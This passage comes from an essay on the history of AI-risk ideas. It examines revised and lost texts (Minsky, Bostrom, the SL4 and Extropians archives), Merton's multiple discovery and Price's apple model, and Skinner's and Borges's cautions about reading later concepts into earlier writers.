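Two different texts of Minsky's afterword to *True Names* are dated 1 October 1984. He labelled one a web version that he had "considerably revised". He called the other a "Society of Mind" version, and it looks like a working draft because several paragraphs appear twice in slightly different words. The sentence "Our goals themselves are ambiguous" is only in the web version, so he may have added it years later. The warning about "the slightest accident of careless design" is in both, so it is much more likely to date from 1984. Checking the book as printed in 1984 would show whether it included either passage.

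Bostrom's paper has the same problem on a smaller scale. The text on his website is a "slightly revised" version of the printed one. Its reference list links to *Creating Friendly AI* at a web address that Yudkowsky's institute adopted only in 2013, so somebody has edited the page since the conference, perhaps only to repair a dead link. The list also gives the date of *Creating Friendly AI* as 2003, the year Bostrom's paperclips appeared, instead of 2001.

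The mailing list archives have also been altered. Yudkowsky's SL4 messages from 2003 and 2004 carry the institute's 2013 web address beneath his name, and the archive pages date from July 2013, so someone evidently replaced the old address throughout. This shows that a person with access could change hundreds of old messages without leaving a note, though it doesn't cast doubt on the paperclips.

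Other texts survive by luck. Clemmensen's *Paths to the Singularity* (1996) set out several ways a singularity might come about. In January 2002 he told SL4 that the paper was lost. Damien Broderick answered "Not lost, I caught it" and posted his own copy. That copy is numbered version 1.243, so there were presumably many earlier versions, and nobody can tell from this one when Clemmensen first had any of the ideas in it.

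A surviving copy can also have a later date than the original. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) discussed Vinge's singularity on the Extropians list that September, and a web page preserves fifteen of the posts. The first, by Hal Finney, is dated 7 September. Only his note at the top shows that he had already sent it to the list on 21 July, seven weeks earlier.

Most of the early messages on the Extropians list, which began in 1991, are not public. Muehlhauser reports that members agreed to keep the first years private, and he considered it nearly impossible to get the permission from everyone involved that publication would require. He gave 1998 as the start of the public record. A reader who had copied the archive pointed out that it includes messages from 1996 and 1997, and Muehlhauser replied, "I probably got the year wrong." About five years of discussion are still missing. Subscribers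 could pass on what they read at the time, so an idea may have spread widely from a message that historians cannot quote.

Early texts can also be missed because of the language they were written in. Lem's story of the discs appeared in Polish half a century before the paperclip example, and in English 21 years before it. Ruling out a link to later writers requires checking every translation, not just the English one. Taylor and Dorin acknowledge that they searched mainly in English and may have missed relevant work in other languages. Most historians of the subject probably have the same limitation, so when they call a text the first, they often mean the first in English.

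### Ideas with several discoverers

This history fits the sociologist Robert Merton's 1961 argument that independent discovery by several people is the normal pattern in science, and that discoveries made by only one person are the ones that need explaining. He said that several people had already discovered this theory before him. He also thought that many discoveries credited to one person would have been made by a second if the first had not published in time.

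Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber studied 264 cases of multiple discovery. Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, showed in 1963 that chance alone could produce a similar pattern. He imagined 1,000 blindfolded men who each reach for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. The expected number of apples with exactly k hands on them is

1,000 × e⁻¹ / k!

which is 368 for no hands and 368 for one hand. The rest compare with Merton and Barber's cases like this:

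| Hands on the apple, or discoverers | Price's apples | Merton and Barber's cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 or more | 19 | 34 |

Price could choose the number of apples and men to suit the data, so the fit is less impressive than it looks. But the model still illustrates that shared discoveries don't require theft or genius, since more than one man touches 42 per cent of the 632 apples that anybody touches.

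In 1966, the year of D. F. Jones's *Colossus*, a writer named Cade argued that nations would have to hand their decisions to "mechanical ministers" or submit to nations that already had. He expected this to end in one supreme authority over the whole Earth. *AI Risk & Opportunity* credits Jones and Cade with the same argument. Both were writing during a nuclear arms race and imagined much the same outcome, but Jones gets there by having two machines join forces, and Cade by having states compete.

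The statistician Stephen Stigler went further in 1980 with what he called Stigler's law, that "no scientific discovery is named after its original discoverer." He named Merton as the law's real discoverer, so that it would apply to itself. The law is partly a joke, but people do name an idea after the text in which most of them met it, which is usually the one that stated it clearly when others were ready to use it.

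For example, people cite Bostrom's 2012 paper for the orthogonality thesis, but a similar idea was already common. In an SL4 message, Yudkowsky recalls his parents and "a number of annoying other people" repeating "the cliche wisdom that intelligence has nothing to do with morality". He thought this was false of humans, and blamed his years of arguing against it for his later mistaken assumption that a superintelligence had to be benevolent. The cliché has no author to credit, and people cite Bostrom because he turned it into a claim about possible minds, with stated exceptions and several separate arguments.

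### Reading later ideas into earlier texts

In 1969 the historian Quentin Skinner criticised scholars who search old books for doctrines that nobody had formulated when those books were written. One of his examples was the fourteenth-century political writer Marsilius of Padua. Scholars had debated whether Marsilius deserved credit for the separation of powers, because he distinguished making laws from carrying them out. Skinner objected that Marsilius could not have meant to contribute to a debate that began long after his death.

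The same objection applies to Muehlhauser's timeline. Its 1947 entry, on Williamson's "With Folded Hands", is headed "Fragility & complexity of human values". Its 1977 entry credits "the treacherous turn" to Ryan's novel about a computer program. These terms are decades younger than the stories, and Williamson had no theory of machine goals that the fragility of values could be part of.

In his defence, Muehlhauser says whose vocabulary he is borrowing, and modern labels help readers find what they are looking for. Readers can also fairly ask whether a story contains a certain mechanism, whatever its author had in mind. But even if Williamson's story contains a mechanism that Bostrom later described, Williamson shouldn't get credit for Bostrom's concept. Merton distinguished an anticipation, which overlaps with the later idea to a real extent, from an adumbration, which only vaguely foreshadows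 it. He warned against people so keen to find precursors that they treat the faintest resemblance as identity.

In his 1951 essay "Kafka and His Precursors", Jorge Luis Borges listed several texts that reminded him of Kafka, among them a paradox of Zeno's and a poem by Robert Browning. Not all of these texts resemble each other, so nobody would have grouped them if Kafka had never written. Borges concluded that a writer creates his own precursors by changing how we read the past.

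The precursors of the paperclip maximiser also had different subjects. Lem mocked governments obsessed with order, Dick wrote about factories that won't hand over control, and Good wondered about a world without consciousness. Someone who had read all three in 1970 would have had no particular reason to connect them. The resemblances can still be real, as Lem's Machine does turn people into useless objects. But a list of precursors partly reflects what its compiler already had in mind.

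### Does it matter?

One reader told Muehlhauser that research into who thought of what doesn't help people decide what to do about AI now. Muehlhauser replied that an accurate history reduces "unwarranted hero worship" and shows how many people were involved. He had also hoped to find a good idea he hadn't seen elsewhere, but admitted that he hadn't.

His main finding was that the ideas "grew and mutated" as they passed from one person to another over many decades, rather than appearing all at once in a few great minds. Borges gives us a reason for caution here, because anyone who collects earlier texts that partly resemble a later one will produce a list that looks like gradual growth. The work of single authors is better evidence, because the steps have dates and we know that the later text builds on the earlier one. Good went from a hint in 1951 to a short statement in 1959 and a definition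 in 1965. Yudkowsky wrote about stupid but stable goals in 2002, and about paperclips and mannequins within three months of each other in 2003.

Muehlhauser's other reason was that history helps us estimate how often people reach conclusions about AI risk independently. If many people arrive at the same worry separately, that is some evidence that the worry is justified. But it is easy to miscount. Turing and Wiener both cited Butler, so they should not be counted as independent of him, at least on the question of whether machines will take control.

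A sceptical reader also complained in the comments that the timeline was a "cherry picked set", because it left out all the clever people who don't believe in an intelligence explosion. Muehlhauser asked him for criticism from before 1993, when the timeline ends. The reader answered that nobody bothers to criticise an idea before it becomes popular. He gave no examples, but he was probably right in general. Someone who considered the danger in 1960 and dismissed it would have had little reason to write an article about it. So even if we count everyone who published the worry, we can't tell what fraction they were of the people who had thought about it.
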